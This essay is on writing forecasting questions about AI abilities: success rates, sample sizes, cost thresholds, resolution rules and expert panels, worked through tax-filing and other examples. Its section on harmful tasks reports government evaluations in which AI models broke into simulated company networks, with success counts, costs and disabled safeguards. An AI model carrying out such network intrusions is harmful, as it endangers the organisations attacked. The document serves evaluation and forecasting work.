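Hugh Loebner launched the Loebner Prize in 1990, and the contest last took place in 2019 without ever awarding its silver medal. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened two years later, when the contest had stopped and no AI could win the medal, however capable. Five people forecast on it, with a median of July 2031, and Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous on October 27, 2021, about a month after it opened.

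Asking for an equivalent test avoids that problem, but someone still has to run one or decide which existing test is close enough. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had 791 forecasters and closed with a community prediction of 60%, but it was not resolved immediately.

Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* relied on opinion. A trader asked its creator, Victor Li, how it would resolve if nobody attempted the Loebner test but some experts thought a system would pass. Li answered that he would resolve yes if he believed the system qualified and most industry experts agreed. He expected AI to qualify but was betting on no, because he doubted that the experts would recognise it. Another trader objected that industry experts are biased, like a car salesman asked how good the car is.

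Naming a prize as the source can also make a question miss a widely known achievement. The Polymarket question on olympiad gold listed the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize as its sources, but Google's and OpenAI's results in July 2025 were not part of either. Late traders were almost certain the question would resolve no. According to Struct, 929 traders had exchanged about $1 million on it.

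Jacob Pfau created the Manifold market on whether AI would out-forecast the Metaculus community before 2026. If there was neither a demonstration nor a late negative result, the market would resolve based on his "subjective credence" that one engineer could get an existing AI to do it in four months. One commenter thought AI could do it in principle but wasn't sure anyone would do it in practice, which is the situation this rule covers.

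The fallback makes the price hard to interpret. Shortly before the deadline, the price on Manifold was 51%. Traders might have been sure that nobody would demonstrate the feat and that Pfau would choose 51%. Or they might have given a 10% chance to a demonstration, 30% to a negative result and 60% to the fallback, and expected Pfau to choose 68%, which also gives 51%. Pfau also had to keep clarifying what he would judge. He considered requiring an average over at least half of Metaculus' questions, then settled on all its yes-or-no questions, and he allowed limited extra training of the model.

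Alexander (2026) wrote in November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. Most of these are specialised systems from startups, and he put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind. His account doesn't show whether a 2025 model could have matched top human forecasters, but engineers could still find out by building a forecasting system around one and testing it on new questions.

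### What surveys mean by "feasible"

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed thousands of machine learning researchers, asks them when various tasks will be feasible. It defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to, and tells respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would. This condition is like Pfau's four months of engineering, but with a much bigger budget. A task can count as feasible without any system being tested on it, so later researchers can find it hard to tell which respondents were right.

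The definition does not include a success rate, and few of the tasks specify one. Writing a novel that reaches the *New York Times* best-seller list requires only one success, and the task sets no limit on how many novels the system may write. Assembling any LEGO set from its instructions seems to require success on every set, but not necessarily on every attempt. Folding laundry requires the speed and quality of the median clothing shop employee, so a reader could take the required success rate to be that employee's.

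At least two tasks do include a percentage. One is to beat the best human StarCraft II players at least 50% of the time, which is a success rate. The other is to beat novices at 50% of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. This percentage is a share of games, so a system could reach it by always winning at half of them and never winning at the rest.

Readers could mistake another set of percentages in the surveys for success rates. Many respondents give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a task will be feasible. If a researcher gives a 50% chance to laundry-folding robots by 2030, the 50% is the researcher's confidence that robots will meet the standard by then, and that standard might be succeeding 99% of the time. Two researchers with the same view of progress could give dates years apart because one imagines a demonstration and the other a product, and the published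 median combines their answers.

### What people argued about

| Question | Words about frequency or evidence | Result or latest status | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's prediction | No "more than 70 per cent chance" of a correct identification | Came true about two decades late | Whether fooling people 30% of the time is enough |
| Chessboard market | "9 out of 10 times" | 12% chance after the creator's rulings | Which prompts and models counted |
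| Olympiad gold by a public AI | One gold-level result | No, July 2025 | Hints and repeated sampling |
| Weakly general AI | "Able to reliably pass" | Open in mid-2026, with a median of September 2027 | Which Turing test counts |
| Loebner silver medal | One award | Ambiguous, October 2021 | The contest had stopped |
| Pfau's forecasting market | His "subjective credence" | 51% shortly before the deadline | Predicting the creator's opinion |

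People argued about the success rate mainly in Turing's case. The required rate also mattered in the chessboard market, since three boards out of four would have satisfied the earlier market but not the later one. But the traders argued mostly about what counted as a fair attempt, so stating a rate reduces disputes only once people agree on the test.

People have argued openly about the word "reliably" less than might be expected, probably because nobody has run the weakly general AI question's Turing test often enough for the lack of a stated success rate to matter. If a system passed two out of three such tests, Metaculus' administrators would have to decide whether that was reliable.

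The olympiad questions were easier to resolve, but their answers depended heavily on conditions that had little to do with mathematical ability. Two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, but one market resolved to "no" within days because the public couldn't use them. That was the correct answer to the question, but it would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether AI could do olympiad mathematics. Ren and Khoja's forecast about eight-hour software tasks did better because it specified a task length, a success rate and an organisation that was already running the test.

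## Choosing a success rate and writing it into a question

It is better for a question writer to base the success rate on what somebody would do with the system than to borrow one from an existing test, as Ren and Khoja apparently did when they asked about eight-hour software tasks at 50%. How often the system has to succeed depends on how serious a failure would be and on whether anyone checks the work.

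### Work that nobody checks

Suppose a company gives a task to an AI and uses the result without checking it. Each success is worth V, each failure costs L, and each attempt costs c. If the success rate is p, the company's average gain per attempt is

pV − (1 − p)L − c

which is above zero when

p > (L + c)/(V + L)

If a success is worth $100, a failure costs $900 and attempts are almost free, the AI has to succeed more than 90% of the time to be worth using. If a failure costs $9,900, it has to succeed more than 99% of the time. The METR researcher who thought some work needs a success rate of at least 98% had in mind tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify. By the same calculation, 98% is the right threshold when a failure costs 49 times what a success earns.

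The threshold rises if the company has a good alternative. A person who charges $60 and never makes a mistake leaves the company $40 better off each time. To beat that when a failure costs $900, the AI has to succeed more than 94% of the time.

Estimating L is the hard part. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) estimated it for US income tax in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, using 100 invented cases. They counted any overpayment in full. They charged a 20% penalty for an underpayment of more than $5,000 or 10% of the tax due, whichever was larger, and counted smaller underpayments as free. If a system declined to answer, they charged $270, the average amount an American spends on filing. The last column below follows from their other figures.

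| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average cost per case | Average cost per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, answering directly | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 | $1,246 |
| o3, answering directly | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 | $14,618 |
| o3, writing a program to calculate the tax | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 | $136 |
| DeepSeek-R1, answering directly | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304 | $1,170 |
| DeepSeek-R1, answering twice and declining if the answers differ | 66 | 12 | 22 | $94 | $290 |

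GPT-5 and the program-writing version of o3 were right about equally often, but GPT-5 cost six times as much because its mistakes were bigger. Using an AI that always answers is cheaper than spending $270 if its success rate p is above 1 − 270/L, where L is the average cost of a mistake. The threshold is 78% for mistakes as expensive as GPT-5's, which GPT-5 just missed, and 98% for mistakes like those o3 made when it answered directly. The required success rate depends on how a system fails as well as on the task.

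DeepSeek-R1 became much cheaper to use when it could answer "I don't know", although its success rate fell from 74% to 66%. A question that counts "I don't know" as a failure would rank this version below the one that always answers, even though it is the better version for a taxpayer.

These costs are rough because a few huge errors dominate the averages. The margin of error on GPT-5's $299 is $288. The models are from 2025, and the figures exclude the cost of running them.

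### Work that somebody can check

If checking is cheap, failures cost little more than the time spent on them. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the cost of a correct answer to a problem as the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it is correct. They count the cost of running the model. If checking each attempt costs k, the cost per checked success is

(c + k)/p

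Suppose a correct answer is worth $1,000, an attempt costs $2 and an automatic check costs $3. At a 5% success rate, each checked success costs $100 on average, and the system would be worth using at any success rate above 0.5%. If an expert has to check each attempt for $300 instead, the minimum rises to about 30%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and it applies to one problem at a time. The specialist averages 50%, but paying for more attempts will not produce a success on the half of its tasks that it never solves.

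The check also has to be accurate. Suppose a system succeeds 5% of the time, and the check accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the check will accept 50 correct answers and about 48 wrong ones. Using the accepted answers is then like using unchecked work from a system that succeeds about 51% of the time.

Retrying also requires that a failed attempt does no damage. In the business tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 11% in all 20. A company could rely on the 89% figure if it could spot and undo each failure. But many failed attempts in those tests ended normally after the agent had changed the records, so somebody would have to find and reverse the changes before trying again.

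A perfect check is worth paying for when (1 − p)L is greater than k, where p is the system's success rate, L is the loss from a failure and k is the cost of the check. If a failure costs the company $900 and a check costs $20, the company should keep checking until the success rate reaches about 98%. For work that is easy to check, a forecast of when a system will reach 98% reliability is therefore also a forecast of when people can stop checking the work.

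### Tasks that do harm

A forecast about a harmful task matters most to the people who would be harmed if it succeeded. They need to know whether attackers would find the system worth using, and an attacker who can try again may accept a low success rate. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and 1% succeed, about ten attacks will succeed each year.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported both a first success and a perfect record. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended simulated company network from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models had broken into a better-defended simulated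 network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts and median costs.

| Model | Network | Successes | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Weakly defended | 3 of 10 attempts | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Better defended | 11 of 11 completed runs | $429 |
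| GPT-6.2 Astra | Better defended | 12 of 12 runs | $168 |

"First succeeded" and "succeeded in every completed run" support different claims about reliability. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Twelve successes in twelve attempts give 95% confidence that the rate is above 78%. Because the networks were different, the results don't show a single success rate rising from 30% to 100%.

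For anyone defending a weak network, the April result was already a good reason to act. At a 30% success rate, an attacker who can retry freely has a 97% chance of getting in within ten attempts. AISI's April test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so attackers may not be able to retry freely against a real network. But even with one attempt per target, an attacker would break into about 30 of 100 similarly weak networks.

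The December tests have limits too. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody defended the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The phrase "every completed run" also leaves out runs that didn't finish. If GPT-6 Astra had one unfinished run and it counted as a failure, its record would be 11 out of 12, and a question that required success in every run would resolve no.

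Once a success rate is close to 100%, cost is a better indicator of the danger than the success rate is. GPT-6.2 Astra did the job at about 40% of GPT-6 Astra's cost. It still matters whether someone quotes the best result or a typical one. The five hours in Constantin's headline come from a single run that cost about $50, while the median run took 15.4 hours.

Evaluators also mix the readings within a single report. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, gives the model an average success rate of 59% on one set of challenges, but reports that it solved 20 of 22 in another set "at least once".

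A question about harm can also require proof that a model lacks an ability, instead of proof that it has it. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, among other things, it "can" attack many well-defended critical systems without human help, but the definition includes no success rate. In an early assessment of GPT-6 Astra, the company wrote that it could not rule that level out. A forecaster could put a number on "rule out" by asking whether testers will show, with 95% confidence, that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time. That would take 299 attempts with no successes.

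### What a question has to specify

The question "Will AI be able to file a correct tax return by 2028?" leaves out how often the AI has to succeed, and recent tests show that much else is missing too.

An AI's success rate depends heavily on what it is allowed to use. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 a set of US tax returns to calculate. It got 38% completely right on its own and 66% with web search. It got 100% right when it wrote a program from the official forms and instructions and then corrected the program using worked examples. Judging by the percentages, Han and colleagues seem to have used 50 returns for the first two results and 40 for the last, so the comparison isn't exact. If the last result was 40 out of 40, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is above 93%.

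The worked examples came from people, so the writer also has to decide whether they count as human help.

The question also needs to define "correct". In *TaxCalcBench*, Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro got 32% of returns right if every checked line had to match exactly, but 52% if each line could be off by up to $5. In one case, Claude Opus 4 used the percentages for each tax bracket and calculated a tax of $2,789. The right answer was $2,792, because the instructions require people with that income to look the amount up in a table. Bock and colleagues also note that the tax authorities publish no answer key, so a resolver needs experts or trusted software to work out the correct return.

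"File" could include collecting the documents, entering the information and calculating the tax. TaxCalcBench tests only the calculation. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a benchmark from a Columbia University group, withholds some of the facts, so the AI has to notice what is missing and ask a simulated taxpayer. Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right on 64.0% of returns, the highest score on that measure. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score for getting the final outcome right, at 81.8%. If a question required an 80% success rate, the answer would be yes if success meant getting the final outcome right and no if it meant getting every key field right.

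The table lists what a writer has to settle and gives one possible set of terms for the tax question.

| Item | Terms for the tax question |
|---|---|
| System and access | One AI product that the public can buy before January 1, 2028, chosen before the tester draws the returns. It may search the web and run programs that it writes, but may not use commercial tax software. |
| Tasks and how to draw them | A random draw from 2,000 secret, invented federal returns for tax year 2026. Accountants write them to match the mix of returns that Americans file. |
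| Success condition | Every line matches, to the dollar, an answer that two accountants reached separately. Nobody has to send the return to the government. |
| Attempts | One per return, so there is no best attempt to choose. |
| Success rate | Different in each of the three versions below. |
| Human help | None, except that a simulated taxpayer answers the AI's questions. |
| Budget | $50 and two hours per return. |
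| Who runs the test | A university laboratory that the question names and a sponsor pays in advance. |
| If nobody runs it by June 30, 2028 | The resolver annuls the question. |

Choosing one product before the draw prevents the tester from trying ten and reporting the best. The ban on tax software is debatable. A taxpayer may not care whether the AI did the calculation or typed the numbers into a program that did, but a forecaster interested in the AI's own reasoning would care.

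### Three versions of the tax question

With those terms in place, each reading of "able to" needs only a sample size and a decision rule.

- Once achieved: "Will the product complete at least 1 of 10 returns correctly?"
- Reliably achieved, at 80%: "Will the product complete at least 160 of 200 returns correctly?"
- Almost always achieved, at 99%: "Will the product complete at least 990 of 1,000 returns correctly?"

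The 80% figure is close to the 78% threshold from GPT-5's mistakes. The next table gives the chance that each version resolves yes at different true success rates for the product.

| True success rate | At least 1 of 10 | At least 160 of 200 | At least 990 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 52% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 75% | over 99.9% | 6% | practically zero |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 54% | practically zero |
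| 85% | over 99.9% | 98% | practically zero |
| 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 58% |
| 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

TaxLab's results suggest that the once-achieved version would resolve yes today. The 80% version probably would not, because the best product got only 64% of returns fully right. However, TaxLab's returns may be harder than the average American's, and an AI that wrote and tested its own tax program might do much better. Nobody has tested enough returns to answer the 99% version.

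A stricter rule would require 95% confidence that the true rate is above 80%. The product would then need 170 correct returns out of 200, and one with a true rate of 85% would have only about an even chance of passing. This rule makes sense for a company deciding whether to stop checking returns. For a forecasting question, comparing the measured rate directly with the threshold is usually better, because readers who see "80%" won't expect the test to require 85%.

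If each return cost $270 to prepare, the answers for a 99% test on 1,000 returns would cost $270,000, or twice that with a second accountant. The tester can spend less by stopping at the 11th wrong return, since the answer must then be no. A product with a 64% success rate would reach that point after about 31 returns on average, and one with a 90% rate after about 110. Only a product close to 99% would need the whole sample. AISI has released a tool called optstop that uses a similar idea, continuing a test where the results are uncertain and stopping where they are precise enough. The tester has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because somebody who can stop whenever the score looks good can get a yes from a lucky streak.

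### When precise terms miss the point

Precise criteria can fail to measure what people wanted to know. The strict test counts Claude Opus 4's $3 error as a failure, just as it would count an overpayment of thousands of dollars. Jurayj and colleagues would put the cost of the $3 error at zero, since it is a small underpayment.

One remedy is to ask about the cost of the errors, for example whether they will average less than $10 per return. This is closer to what a taxpayer cares about, but one enormous mistake can change the average, so measuring it takes many returns. A simpler remedy is to keep the success rate and add a separate limit on serious failures. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating safety this way, as a hard constraint. The 80% version could also require that none of the 200 returns contains an error over $5,000. Passing would give 95% confidence that such errors affect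 fewer than about 1.5% of returns.

Tests also become outdated. AISI spent five months building the network for its December test, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". A question about passing "AISI's hardest test" would change meaning every time AISI built a new one, so the writer should name a particular version.

A very detailed question may also describe a test that nobody runs, as happened with several questions about the Turing test. Annulling such a question avoids a false no but can bias the forecast. If laboratories run the test only when they expect a product to pass, the question will usually be annulled when the answer would have been no. Forecasters should then raise their probabilities, which makes the published forecast too optimistic about AI in general.

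Paying for the test in advance solves this. If there isn't enough money to test everything, a sponsor could open 50 questions, pick five at random, pay for those tests and annul the other 45 questions. Forecasters would have a reason to take all 50 seriously, and the choice of tests wouldn't depend on how good the systems looked.

### Letting experts decide

A panel of experts can deal with problems that the question writer didn't foresee, such as AISI's setup error. Suppose a market had asked whether a model would break into the December network by the end of 2026. Few writers would have included a rule about accidental extra access. A panel could examine whether the access made a difference, while a resolver with only the written terms would have to ignore the error or annul the question.

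Panels also make fewer mistakes than a single arbiter if their members judge independently. If each of five experts has an 80% chance of judging a doubtful case correctly, the majority will be right about 94% of the time.

That calculation assumes they are all answering the same question. If three members of a panel think an AI is "able" to do something once it has succeeded a single time, and two think it must succeed dependably, the vote will show only how many hold each view.

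Experts are therefore more useful for judging attempts than for judging ability. In the tax question, accountants could decide whether an unusual return is correct, and the written rule would still determine how many correct returns are enough. Whoever writes the question should name the panel's members or explain how they will be chosen. The members should judge each return without knowing which product prepared it, and none should have bet on the result.

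If the accountants handle disputes by reconsidering only the returns that the AI got wrong, its score can only go up, so they should also recheck a random sample of the returns that it apparently got right.

A panel could also serve as the fallback when nobody runs the test. It should receive the required success rate in writing and estimate from whatever evidence exists whether a product would have met it. Its answer would be less trustworthy than a test result but more informative than annulling the question.

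### Asking about several success rates at once

A writer who can't decide between 80% and 99% can ask about both. A single test on 1,000 returns could answer questions about 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. It would take no more work than a test for 99% alone, except that the 99% test could stop at the 11th error, when the system would already have failed.

Asking a separate question for each success rate also shows where forecasters disagree. Suppose one person gives a 97% chance that a product will reach a 50% success rate, a 70% chance that it will reach 80% and a 10% chance that it will reach 99%. Another gives 95%, 65% and 50%. They nearly agree about the two lower rates but disagree about whether the product will become almost error-free. A single forecast from each person would not show this pattern. Each person's answers also have to be consistent, since reaching 99% can't be more likely than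 reaching 80%.

The main drawback is that four questions may each attract fewer forecasters than one would, and prediction markets with few traders are less accurate. One way to avoid this is to ask for a number, as in "What percentage of 1,000 returns will the product complete correctly?" Each forecaster assigns probabilities across the possible results, and readers can work out the chance of reaching any success rate they care about. The forecasts need to be detailed near the top of the scale, because going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors.

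This approach suits a public question better than a single threshold because readers have different amounts at stake. A taxpayer whose mistakes would cost about $1,250 each could look up the chance of reaching 80%. An accounting firm that would lose $9,900 on a mistake and earn $100 on a correct return could look up the chance of reaching 99%.
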